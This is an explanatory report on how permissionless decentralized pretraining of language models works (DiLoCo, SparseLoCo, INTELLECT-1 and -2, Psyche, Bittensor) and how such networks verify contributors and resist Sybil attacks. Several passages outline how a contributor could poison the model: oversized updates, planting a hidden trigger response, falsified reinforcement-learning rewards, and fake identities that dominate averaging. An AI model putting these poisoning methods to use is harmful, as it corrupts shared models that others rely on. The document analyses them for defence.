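# Trust and Verification in Permissionless Decentralized Pretraining of Language Models

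## How strangers' computers can train one language model

Permissionless decentralized pretraining is a way to build a large language model on computers that belong to many unrelated people. Anyone who meets the published technical or payment conditions can connect a machine over the internet and do part of the work, without individual approval. In the most common design, each machine periodically sends back a large file of numbers, its proposed change to the model, and the network must decide whether to average that file into the shared copy. This is hard because nothing visible in the file shows how it was produced. Half an hour of honest computation, a copy of somebody else's upload and a deliberate attempt to damage the model can all produce files of the same format and size.

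A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Pretraining is the first stage of setting them. The model reads a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how poorly those probabilities matched the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer, usually AdamW, then uses the gradient to change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A pretraining run repeats this process, called a step, many thousands of times on fresh text.

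The standard way to use many processors at once is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the weights and works on different text, and the machines average their gradients before each step. This is practical in a data centre, where links carry up to 3.2 terabits per second. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports links of between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second for a 10-billion-parameter run across three continents. Home connections are slower still, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per number, an update to a 10-billion-parameter model is 40 gigabytes. Uploading it at that speed takes about 90 minutes, whereas a machine with eight data-centre processors took about 23 seconds to compute one step of INTELLECT-1.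 For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI estimates that averaging at every step over home connections would take 5,000 years.

### Training alone, then averaging

The usual remedy is to exchange updates far less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that most later systems adapt. One round goes as follows.

1. Each of *k* contributors copies the current shared weights, θ.
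2. Each trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own share of the text, with no communication, and ends with different weights, θᵢ.
3. Each sends the difference Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This is the pseudo-gradient: it plays the part of a gradient but sums up *H* steps of movement.
4. The network averages the pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / *k*.
5. An outer optimizer updates the shared weights, in the simplest case by θ ← θ − αΔ, where α is a step size. Everyone copies the result and the next round begins.

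When α is 1, the new shared model is the average of the contributors' models. DiLoCo adds momentum to the last step, so part of each round's update carries over into the next.

In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight workers and *H* = 500. It reached a perplexity (a transformed loss, where lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation, while communicating 500 times less. Both models had first trained for 24,000 ordinary steps, but starting DiLoCo from random weights instead raised perplexity by only about 0.1. However, Epoch AI interprets later scaling experiments as showing that going from one node to eight wastes about a third of the computation. It extrapolates that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation to match a centralized run, though this is far beyond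 anything researchers have measured.

Local training also makes the stranger's file harder to judge. A gradient in ordinary data parallelism reflects one step on one batch of text, whereas a pseudo-gradient from INTELLECT-1 reflected 100 steps and 38 minutes of work that nobody else observed. Reproducing it would have required redoing all of that work.

### Making each update smaller

Exchanging data less often does not shrink each exchange, which is still 40 gigabytes in the example above. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) describes SparseLoCo, a method that shrinks the pseudo-gradient in two ways. Top-k sparsification keeps only the entries of largest magnitude. Quantization then rounds each remaining entry to one of a few levels (four with 2 bits).

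In a technique called error feedback, each contributor keeps the dropped entries in a private buffer, shrinks the buffer slightly every round (by 5% in these experiments) and adds it to the next pseudo-gradient before choosing what to send. If a weight needs a small change in the same direction round after round, those changes add up in the buffer until the weight's entry is large enough to send.

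*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an open 72-billion-parameter run compressed its updates. The software cuts each update into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each entry sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. At that ratio, the 40-gigabyte update shrinks to roughly 270 megabytes, and the upload time falls from 90 minutes to 36 seconds. Downloads grow with the size of the group because each contributor fetches everyone else's file and does the averaging itself. With twenty contributors, that is about 5 gigabytes a round.

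Training on only 2 or 3% of the information could make a model much worse. Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight workers. The workers exchanged updates every 15 steps, except in the ordinary run. The totals below are the size of one update times the number of exchanges.

| Method | Exchanges | Size of one update | Total per worker | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
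| Ordinary data parallelism | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2.5 TB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 163 | 17.2 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of entries | 163 | 5.45 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

The third row nearly matches ordinary training and beats DiLoCo, which sends thirty times as much data. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that the buffer does the job of DiLoCo's momentum, because it also carries past movement forward. As evidence, they report that DiLoCo's loss rises from 2.760 to 2.868 without momentum, but is 2.759 when each worker keeps its own momentum locally. The models and groups are small, but the direction of the result is encouraging for slow connections.

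A contributor's file now depends on a buffer that the contributor has built up over all its earlier rounds. To recompute the file, a checker therefore needs that buffer as well as the shared weights and the assigned text.

### Splitting the model by layers

Everything so far assumes that each contributor can hold the whole model in memory. The weights of a model with 10 billion parameters take 40 gigabytes at 32 bits each. AdamW stores two more numbers for each weight, which brings the total to 120 gigabytes, more than any consumer graphics card has.

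Pipeline parallelism gets around this by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. The machine with the first layers processes the text and passes its intermediate results, the activations, to the machine with the next layers, and so on until the last one computes the loss. Gradients then travel back along the same route. Several machines hold copies of each group of layers, or stage, and average their weights from time to time. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B this way, in seven stages.

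In Pluralis-8B, the activations passed between stages contain 5,120 numbers per token, so a 4,096-token sequence produces 671 megabits at every stage boundary, at 32 bits per number. A 200-megabit-per-second connection needs more than three seconds to carry that much data in each direction, for every sequence. The machines also can't save up these exchanges for later, as they can in DiLoCo, because a stage can't start work until the activations arrive.

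Activations are also harder to compress than gradients. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) points out that when separate workers compress their gradients, the errors can average out. In a pipeline, each stage builds on the output of the one before, so the errors "accumulate with depth" (*ResBM*, 2026).

*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the errors by changing the model. It forces every layer to write its output into one shared subspace with *k* dimensions, where *k* is much smaller than the full width *d*. Sender and receiver both hold the same *d* × *k* matrix U that spans the subspace. The sender subtracts the parts of the activation that the receiver can compute (the fixed codes for each token and its position), multiplies the remainder by U, and transmits *k* numbers per token. The receiver multiplies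 by the transpose of U, adds the known parts back and recovers the activation exactly. This method restricts the weights, but the paper reports that the restriction did not slow learning, and that models trained over 80-megabit links converged as well as models on 100-gigabit ones. In Pluralis-8B, *k* was about 51, which cuts the 671 megabits to under 7.

*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying SparseLoCo between copies of a model, with each copy's stages spread over several machines.

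In a pipeline, a contributor no longer submits a change to the whole model, so checking whether its work lowers the loss requires machines for all the other stages. A wrong activation also affects every later stage before any averaging has taken place.

### Ledgers, tokens and validators

Strangers who work together for pay need a record of who took part and what each is owed, and they may not want any one of them to keep it. They can use a blockchain to store this record. NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) describes blockchains as "tamper evident and tamper resistant digital ledgers" that operate without a central repository and usually without a central authority. The ledger groups its entries into blocks, and many computers hold copies. Contributors receive their pay in tokens, which are units of value that the ledger tracks.

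Bittensor is the blockchain behind several of the open training runs. According to Bittensor's *The network*, the chain adds a block every 12 seconds and pays out a token called TAO, while the useful work happens off the chain in markets called subnets. The chain doesn't store models or pseudo-gradients. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues built a scoring system called Gauntlet for one subnet and describe it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). Gauntlet's contributors put their files in rented cloud storage and publish only the access keys on the blockchain.

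Validators then download the files, score them and post the scores. A validator must have stake behind it, meaning tokens locked up as a deposit, and the chain weights validators' scores by their stake when combining them. Bittensor's terms can mislead readers who know Bitcoin. Its *questions and answers* explains that "miners" produce the work (here, training), "validators" judge it, and neither group adds or checks blocks. The Opentensor Foundation does that under proof of authority, an arrangement in which designated parties maintain the chain.

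The ledger can show that a validator posted a certain score at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since, but the score's accuracy depends on the validator's test. A network can also work without a blockchain. In Agora, the operator's server admits each machine and signs a credential, and other machines check the signature.

### Bad contributors and what to ask of them

Three kinds of contributor can spoil a training run. One is the faulty contributor, who means well but whose hardware, software or connection fails. For example, their computer may have downloaded an old copy of the model's weights, so averaging in its updates undoes some of the run's progress. Avraham and colleagues prevent this by leaving newcomers' updates out of the average until they have caught up.

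A lazy contributor wants to be paid without doing the computation. Lidin and colleagues describe two ways to do this in Gauntlet's setting. The contributor can copy another contributor's pseudo-gradient and post it before the deadline, or register several times and upload the same file under each name. Lazy contributors aren't trying to harm the model, and a copied file may well improve it, but honest contributors lose part of their pay to someone who didn't do the work.

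A malicious contributor wants to damage the model or plant a behavior in it. The crude way is to send an oversized update. If twenty contributors have equal weight in a plain average and one multiplies its update by 1,000, the model moves about fifty times as far as in a normal round, in a direction that contributor chose. Lidin and colleagues note that one such update can damage the model before the scoring system reacts. A subtler attacker would send an update that teaches ordinary text prediction and also a hidden response to some rare phrase.

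A badly scaled update may be an attack, a bug, or a clumsy attempt to earn a higher score, and nobody can tell which from the file alone. Computer scientists therefore often use the term "Byzantine" for a contributor that may send anything for any reason. Defences against Byzantine contributors cover both faults and malice, but they do little about laziness, because an update that a lazy contributor copies from someone else is still a good update.

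The network has to establish who each contributor is, whether they computed their update, whether it helps the model, and whether it could do harm. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A copied update can help the model even though its sender computed nothing. An update honestly computed from outdated weights may make the model worse. An update that adds a hidden response could come from genuine training and lower the loss on every ordinary text. Identity matters for all four questions because a limit on any one contributor's pay or influence means little if one person can pose as fifteen contributors.

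Two of the questions can conflict. Lidin and colleagues observe that a contributor may improve on the prescribed computation, for example by training on more text than the rules require. A network that accepts only the prescribed steps would reject that contributor. If it judged only the result, it would pay that contributor more, but it would also pay the copyist.

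## Vetted and whitelisted contributors: INTELLECT-1, INTELLECT-2 and Psyche

An operator who chooses the contributors avoids much of the difficulty of judging strangers' updates. A company that knows a machine's owner, or at least recognises the account name, can accept the work on trust and disconnect the machine if something goes wrong. Prime Intellect, which builds software for decentralized training, relied on this kind of trust for its INTELLECT-1 run and for part of INTELLECT-2. The AI developer Nous Research relied on it for Psyche, a training network coordinated through a blockchain. Both companies describe their projects as open, a term that covers several different things.

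### What "open" can mean

Distributed training splits the work among many machines, whoever owns them. A run across thousands of processors inside one company's data centre counts as distributed.

Writers use "decentralized" loosely. Some mean that the machines are in different places, some that the machines have different owners, and some that no single party makes the decisions. A run can use machines on three continents with thirty owners while one company still writes the software, picks the training text and decides when to stop.

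Prime Intellect open-sourced INTELLECT-1, releasing its weights, intermediate checkpoints, training data and code. The model's information page (Prime Intellect, *INTELLECT-1*, 2024) lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model but did not give anyone the right to join the training run.

In a permissionless run, nobody approves contributors individually, but the published conditions for joining can still be hard to meet. A run that required every contributor to supply a thousand data-centre processors would be formally permissionless but exclude almost everybody.

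The term "trustless" comes from blockchain engineering, where it describes a system whose users can check what matters to them and so don't need to rely on anyone's honesty. AI developers use it less strictly. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "trusted centralized nodes" with "trustless decentralized nodes", but "trustless" here means only that the operator does not trust the decentralized machines, and the owners of those machines still had to trust the operator.

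### INTELLECT-1: volunteers on a private network

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. The run started with four nodes, each a server with eight Nvidia H100 processors, and grew to as many as 14 nodes, with 112 processors in total. Jaghouar and colleagues credit 30 compute providers, whose machines joined and left during the run. The machines spent 83% of their time computing when they were spread across North America, Europe and Asia, and 96% when they were all in the United States.

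Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone" to contribute, but through the company's platform, with easier ways for people to connect their own hardware planned for later. Neither the post nor the technical report explains how Prime Intellect approved contributors, or whether a person reviewed each one. The company did control who could join, because all the machines communicated over one virtual private network, which it set up with a commercial service called Tailscale. A machine can join such a network only with credentials from its administrator, so Prime Intellect could refuse or remove any contributor. INTELLECT-1 was therefore distributed, open source and partly decentralized, but not permissionless in any strong sense.

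Membership also depended on one small central database, the master key-value store. Each machine sent it a heartbeat signal every two seconds, and the software removed any machine that had been silent for six seconds. A heartbeat shows only that a machine is switched on and connected, so a machine that sent regular heartbeats and worthless updates would have stayed in the group.

Not all approved contributors gave their names publicly. The acknowledgements thank firms such as Hugging Face, Arcee AI and SemiAnalysis alongside @mev_pete, @skre_0 and washout_segment_0b. Prime Intellect may have known more about these people than it published, perhaps from payment details, but an outsider cannot tell whether the 30 providers were 30 separate people. The model's information page lists 28 names, including Prime Intellect.

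#### What an approved machine could have done

The technical report describes no test of whether a contributor's update was honest, and one would have been difficult to add because the machines averaged their updates with a ring all-reduce. In this method, the machines form a circle, and each splits its pseudo-gradient into as many pieces as there are machines. Each machine sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on. After one trip around the circle, every piece is fully summed, and a second trip gives every machine a copy of the totals.

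This saves bandwidth, but no machine receives another's full update. Most of what arrives is a partial sum of several contributors' numbers, so no one could have scored each contributor's update separately. A dishonest machine could have falsified its own update, and could also have altered the running totals it passed on, erasing its neighbours' work.

Compression did not offer protection either. Before sending a set of numbers, the software computed their mean and standard deviation and clipped any value more than six standard deviations from the mean. This limits a single extreme value, but if a contributor multiplies its entire update by 1,000, the standard deviation and the clipping limits also grow by a factor of 1,000.

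Newcomers also had to trust their peers. A joining machine downloaded the model and optimizer state directly from a machine already in the run, while the others paused for the 30 to 60 minutes this took. The report mentions no check that the copy was genuine.

In practice, the safeguard was human supervision. Prime Intellect ran a public dashboard that showed the run's progress, and staff could step in. When four of the twelve active nodes dropped out together, the team restarted from a saved checkpoint because losing that many nodes at once can make training unstable. Restarting would also have undone a crude attack, though it would have discarded the work since the last checkpoint. It would not have helped against an update that planted a hidden response and left the loss unchanged, because nobody would have known to restart. The incident also suggests a simpler kind of sabotage, in which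 someone who supplies several machines disconnects them all at once.

Contributors had little reason to fake their computation. Jaghouar and colleagues call them sponsors and mention no payment for work done, so anyone who cheated would have gained only a mention in the acknowledgements. Trusting contributors this way works better with volunteers than it would in a market where every accepted update earns money.

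#### How good the model was

The report compares INTELLECT-1 with models of similar size that other developers trained in data centres. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the three comparison models shown are from Meta. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and guessing gets 25% of them right. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, ARC-C covers school science, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems.

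| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-C | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | 1T | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7B | 1T | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 | 9.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13B | 1T | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7B | 2T | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 | 13.5 |

INTELLECT-1 scored about the same as LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from early 2023, and well below LLaMA-13B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. It's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from training over the internet, because the models also differ in design and training text. A fair test would have required training the same model centrally on the same data, which Prime Intellect did not do. The scores do show that no contributor ruined the model, by accident or on purpose.

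A later version, INTELLECT-1-Instruct, scored 49.9 on MMLU and 38.6 on GSM8K. The improvement is weak evidence about decentralized training because it came from work done after the distributed run ended. That work drew partly on the output probabilities of Meta's much larger Llama-3.1-405B.

### INTELLECT-2: open workers, trusted trainers

In its next project, INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect opened reinforcement learning, rather than pretraining, to contributors. The project started with QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that could already reason through problems at length, and improved it. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the optimizer makes the better answers more probable. Each cycle used 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics and programming problems, or 4,096 answers.

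Strangers' machines, called inference workers, generated the answers, and a trusted cluster computed every change to the weights. Generating the answers took about four and a half times as much computation as training on them, so the inference workers did roughly 80% of the computation. They could also use less powerful hardware. Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, says a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough.

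This division prevents inference workers from sending pseudo-gradients, the most dangerous thing a stranger can send. They upload only text and some supporting numbers, so they cannot directly push the weights in a direction of their choosing. Text is also easier to check than a weight update. Validators used TOPLOC, which compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, to confirm that the right model had produced an answer.

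#### Registration, invitation and firewall

Jaghouar and colleagues describe how a machine joined.

1. The owner installs the worker software, which inspects the graphics card, memory, storage and internet connection and reports anything unsuitable.
2. The software uploads the machine's details and internet address to a discovery service, and registers the machine on a blockchain ledger.
3. The machine then waits. It does not know the address of the orchestrator, the central server that hands out work.
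4. The orchestrator looks through the discovery service for new machines and sends each an invitation. The invitation carries a cryptographic signature that covers the machine's ledger address and the particular run.
5. The ledger checks the signature and marks the machine as an active contributor. The machine starts sending heartbeats, and the orchestrator's replies contain its tasks.

The stated purpose of having contributors wait for an invitation is to protect the orchestrator, not to approve applicants. Attackers can't easily flood a server with traffic if they don't know where it is. A firewall protected the relay servers that distributed new weights. It accepted traffic only from machines currently active in the run, limited how many requests each address could make and let the operator quickly block any machine that misbehaved.

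Prime Intellect announced INTELLECT-2 as a run to which anyone could "permissionlessly contribute". That seems a fair description for the inference workers, since the published conditions were technical and the INTELLECT-2 report doesn't mention anyone deciding whom to invite. But the operator could still have withheld an invitation, and an excluded machine had no other way to join.

Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge in their report that the orchestrator and discovery service were centralized, which made coordination simpler but meant that either could bring down the run. They write that this arrangement relies on trust in ways that may not suit "more distributed or permissionless environments", and they planned to replace it with a peer-to-peer directory. The worker software also needed direct access to Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, which excluded machines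 in clusters that do not expose it.

Prime Intellect also favoured safety over decentralization by distributing the 62-gigabyte weight files through trusted relays. If workers had passed the files among themselves, they would have had to reveal their internet addresses to one another, and a malicious worker could then have attacked the rest. Prime Intellect gave each checkpoint a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, so workers could detect a damaged or substituted copy. Distribution took 14 minutes on average, while workers continued to generate answers from older weights.

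#### What the checks left open

Output checks replaced personal approval for the workers, but the trainer, validators and relays were still trusted without any checks. A dishonest party in control of the training cluster could have changed the model in any way, and no contributor could have noticed. Contributors also ran software and tasks that the orchestrator sent them, including code written by the model, which the worker software confined to a restricted environment.

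A worker that submitted a bad file could be slashed and evicted. These penalties may not have deterred much, because the system ran on a testnet, a trial blockchain whose tokens usually have no market value, and an evicted contributor could try to register again under a new address.

The most interesting gap is that workers computed the rewards for their own answers, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. TOPLOC can show that the right model wrote an answer, but not that the answer is correct. The only check on rewards that the report lists is that they fall within set bounds, which a false 1 would pass. A worker could therefore have generated answers honestly but swapped their rewards, training the model to prefer its mistakes. Recomputing the rewards on a trusted machine would close this gap. This would take little compute for mathematics, where the check is mostly a comparison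 with a known solution, but more for programming problems, which require running tests.

There is no sign that anyone tried this. INTELLECT-2's acknowledgements list 18 contributors, eight of whom had supplied machines to INTELLECT-1 under the same names. Contributors can earn trust under a pseudonym, since Prime Intellect had already observed those eight during a 42-day run without needing to know who they were. INTELLECT-2 therefore tested open admission on a small and fairly familiar group.

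After two weeks of experiments, INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 76.6 for QwQ-32B, and 67.8 against 66.1 on a programming benchmark. The two were almost equal on the 2025 AIME, at 64.9 and 64.8, and INTELLECT-2 did slightly worse at following instructions, with 81.5 against 83.4. Jaghouar and colleagues had also hoped to teach the model to think for a requested number of tokens, but it did not learn to do this reliably. The gains are small, and they do not help solve the pretraining problem, because the machines that computed the weight updates were all trusted.

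### Psyche: a public coordinator and a private guest list

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a design for pretraining models on other people's machines, with coordination moved from a company's server to a blockchain. The coordinator is a smart contract, a program that is stored on a blockchain and runs by published rules. It runs on Solana, where it holds the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next and supplies the random numbers used to assign work. The participating machines, called clients, send the large files directly to one another.

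Like SparseLoCo, Psyche's compression method, DisTrO, sends only the largest parts of an update, but its clients exchange results at every step. Each client keeps a running average of its past gradients and uses the discrete cosine transform to convert it into a sum of waves. It then sends only the strongest waves, or, in the most compressed mode, only their positions and signs. Nous Research introduced this mode to save bandwidth, but it should also limit the crudest attack, in which a client scales up its update. Multiplying a number by 1,000 doesn't change its sign, although a dishonest client can still send the wrong signs.

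Training proceeds in epochs of, for example, 500 steps. The coordinator waits until enough clients have connected, and the clients then download the current model from a public website or from one another. At each step the coordinator publishes a random seed that determines which text each client trains on. The clients compute and share their results, and begin the next step while the results are still in transit. Some clients also serve as witnesses and report to the coordinator what they have received. If too few witnesses report or too many clients leave, the run stops at a checkpoint until more clients join. Otherwise it continues to the end of the epoch, when clients can join or leave without disruption.

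#### What the witnesses can show

A witness reports with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set. The filter starts as *m* bits, all 0. To add an item, the witness applies *k* hash functions, each of which maps the item to a position in the filter, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test for an item, the coordinator computes the same *k* positions. If any of those bits is 0, the item is not in the set. If all are 1, the item is probably in the set, though other items may have set those bits. After *n* items, the chance of such a false match is about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k. With ten bits per item and seven hash functions, the chance is 0.8%, so a witness can report on a hundred large files in 125 bytes.

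A witness report is good evidence that an update was available to the network but no evidence that it was correct. The Bloom filter records only that a file arrived, and a file full of random signs enters it as easily as an honest update. Nous Research's article lists verifying the "liveness and correctness of other clients" as a client duty under the heading of witnessing, but later describes the filter's purpose more exactly as checking that clients have shared their results.

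Some clients were supposed to check correctness by repeating others' work and comparing the results, a separate activity called verifying. Nous Research had a theoretical model for this but wrote that "a practical implementation is still an open problem". Two honest clients rarely produce identical results, because rounding differs between processors and each client holds a slightly different copy of the model, so a verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate. A verifier that tolerates too little will punish honest clients, but one that tolerates too much will let an attacker push the model a little at every step. LambdaClass, a software firm that helped to build Psyche, was equally tentative in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, which says that selected nodes "should recompute" the training of others and that the developers were still exploring ways to measure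 similarity.

*Welcome to Psyche*, the front page of Psyche's documentation, nonetheless describes a system built to preserve the integrity of training "without requiring participants to trust each other". This claim is reasonable for the coordinator, because anyone can read the contract and see which phase a run is in, but it was still a goal for the updates themselves.

#### Who could join

With no working test of correctness, Nous Research controlled who could contribute. Its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* explains that the company would centrally screen contributors to the testnet and whitelist their machines, with a permissionless network to follow "over time". An earlier test of the software, in 2024, trained a 15-billion-parameter model for more than 11,000 steps on machines from five named suppliers, including Oracle and Lambda Labs.

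The announcement promised a mixture of data-centre and consumer hardware, but the hardware requirement for joining the first large run was far higher. In the forum thread *Doing a new 5090 build what are the odds we get to*, the owner of a single high-end gaming card asked about contributing and was told that the project was "onboarding groups with 64 H100s for now", with smaller contributions to follow. One such group would have provided more than half of the computing power that INTELLECT-1 used at its peak.

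Psyche's hardware requirement and whitelist provided protection that verification could not yet provide. Psyche identifies each client by a cryptographic key that the client generates for free, so keys alone would not stop one person from appearing as a hundred clients. Requiring 64 H100s makes that expensive, and a firm that has introduced itself to the operator has a reputation to lose. The whitelist could not stop an approved client from skipping its assigned text, sending made-up but plausible results or nudging the model towards some hidden behaviour. It also could not protect the run if an outsider broke into an approved client's machines.

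#### Consilience-40B and after

The first large run on Psyche was Consilience-40B, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research planned to train on 20 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as INTELLECT-1 used. Most of the text came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, with added text in other languages and computer code. Nous Research chose general text over material that would raise benchmark scores, and planned to release the model both before and after a final stage of training on selected data.

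Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* described Consilience in the past tense, as the largest distributed pretraining run to that date in both parameters and data, and as proof that training over the internet was possible at that scale. The company now wanted to move "from provability to performance". It would use Psyche to run a series of smaller experiments on training recipes and to train a version of its Hermes 4 model from ByteDance's existing Seed-OSS-36B model. Nous Research's forum index, *Updates & Announcements*, lists a post called "Psyche - Future Directions" under 9 October 2025, so this change of plan probably dates from around then.

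The announcement gives no final token count, loss or benchmark score for Consilience, so it's unclear how much of the 20-trillion-token plan the run completed. The run is therefore weaker evidence than INTELLECT-1, which completed its planned training and published its results. It does support the engineering claim that a blockchain contract can coordinate a large pretraining run among approved firms, but it didn't test whether the network could resist a dishonest participant.

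*The Next Phase of Psyche* also describes the new runs as taking place in the open, under smart contracts with "no human intermediary". This refers to how the network coordinates training, and the post announces no change to who may contribute. When Nous Research first announced Psyche, it wrote that training could be open to anyone or limited to a trusted group, so the software may already permit open runs. If the company held an open run without a working verifier, a stranger with a new key could send arbitrary signs, and the witnesses would correctly report that the signs had arrived.

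## Fake identities and what makes them costly

In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many contributors, which Psyche's free keys would allow. Any rule that counts contributors, whether to pay them, average their updates or give them votes, then counts that person many times. A permissionless network has no whitelist to prevent this, so it has to make extra identities expensive.

### Douceur's result

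*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the problem of one party presenting several identities to a network. It showed that without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, a party can do this except under conditions that a large network cannot realistically meet.

Without an authority, a network can test newcomers directly or rely on existing members to vouch for them. A direct test must give each identity a task that one party could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest machine the network wants to admit, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can solve ρ puzzles in the same time and present ρ identities. If the network tests newcomers one after another, even a weak attacker can present any number of identities by reusing the same machine.

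Vouching can make matters worse. If a newcomer needs three existing members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets three identities in can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one weak machine can gain extra identities if members run their tests at different times. If there are 100 honest members and each newcomer needs ten to vouch for it, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and gain ten identities. A network that can tolerate a third of its identities being bad can then tolerate only one bad party in thirty.

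Douceur concludes that, to prevent fake identities, a network without an authority needs all parties to have nearly equal resources, must test every identity at the same time, and must require more vouchers than there are bad parties. He proves these limits, but his claim that no large network can meet the conditions is a judgement about practice. A training run comes fairly close to testing every identity at once, because each must submit a fresh update by the same deadline every round, but this helps only if the network can tell fresh work from copied work. Contributors will not have nearly equal resources, since one may own a gaming card and another a data centre.

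### What extra identities buy in a training run

The simplest way to gain from fake identities is to get paid more than once for the same work. Fake identities can also give an attacker more influence over the model. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run that first used Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues averaged the 15 highest-scoring updates with equal weight, regardless of how many processors had produced each one. An attacker who submitted ten of those updates under different identities would have supplied two-thirds of the average.

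Covenant-72B raised the limit to 20. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 identities submitted updates each round and 16.9 had them included in the combined update. Nine identities would therefore have been a majority of those included in a typical round. Each identity was supposed to run at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so nine honest-looking ones would have needed 72, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a company.

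An attacker may not need a majority. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) surveys systems in which many parties train a shared model on their own data. It describes an experiment in which two fake identities were enough to make a model classify handwritten 1s as 7s. A digit classifier is much simpler than a language model, so this number may not carry over.

Some networks also let contributors vote on whether to accept a new version of the model. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tested this with an attacker who could create identities freely, and found that giving each machine one vote fails once the fake identities outnumber the honest ones. Fake identities can also do harm without voting or training. If a network has a fixed number of places, each idle identity may keep an honest contributor out.

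### What each remedy makes scarce

Every remedy ties identities to something that an attacker cannot copy for free. The choice also decides which honest people can take part.

| Remedy | What it makes scarce | Whom it tends to exclude | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | Money spent on each identity | People who would earn less than the fee | Buy any identity that earns more than it costs |
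| Limited slots | Places in the network | Newcomers and small contributors | Hold many of the places |
| Stake | Capital locked as a deposit | People with hardware but little capital | Gain influence by being rich |
| Continuous work | Computing time | Owners of slow or unreliable machines | Split a large cluster into many identities |
| Certified hardware | Genuine devices | Owners of devices without a built-in key | Buy many devices |
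| Verified accounts | People or registered firms | Anyone who lacks papers or wants anonymity | Borrow or steal accounts |

Weighting identities by stake limits the benefit of creating fake ones better than counting each identity equally does. A person who divides 100 tokens among ten identities still has 100 tokens, so the ten together get the same weight as one identity holding them all. *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (2018) studies blockchains whose token holders group their stake into pools, and finds that the minimum stake a Sybil attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of pools. This protects the network from attackers who have many identities but little money, though it doesn't stop an attacker who can afford the stake.

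In decentralized training, the most natural way to limit fake identities is to require training work from each one. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2021) proposes that a newcomer compute honest gradients for many steps in a row before any of its work counts. This is meant to keep an attacker's influence proportional to its computing power. One machine could qualify two identities in turn, but it could not then keep both working at full speed. The method depends on being able to check the gradients. The paper calls it a heuristic, and the main experiments used a fixed group of 16 machines with no newcomers.

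Requiring each new identity to solve a computational puzzle is a much weaker version of the same idea. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* compared its own method with a puzzle that took five seconds of processor time per identity. At that rate, a single processor can create a thousand identities in 83 minutes. The paper's own method did better. It gives more weight to identities with a record of useful contributions, but an attacker can still behave well for a while under several names. Something similar has happened on Templar, the Bittensor subnet where Gauntlet runs. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar* describes contributors who did good work until their scores were high, then switched off their machines and relied on their reputations.

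Certified hardware is usually a chip with a built-in secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The key can show that two identities run on different chips, but not that the chips have different owners. Certified hardware also brings back a central authority, because the network has to trust the manufacturer. Douceur makes the same point about identifying machines by their internet addresses, which implicitly relies on the organisation that allocates the addresses.

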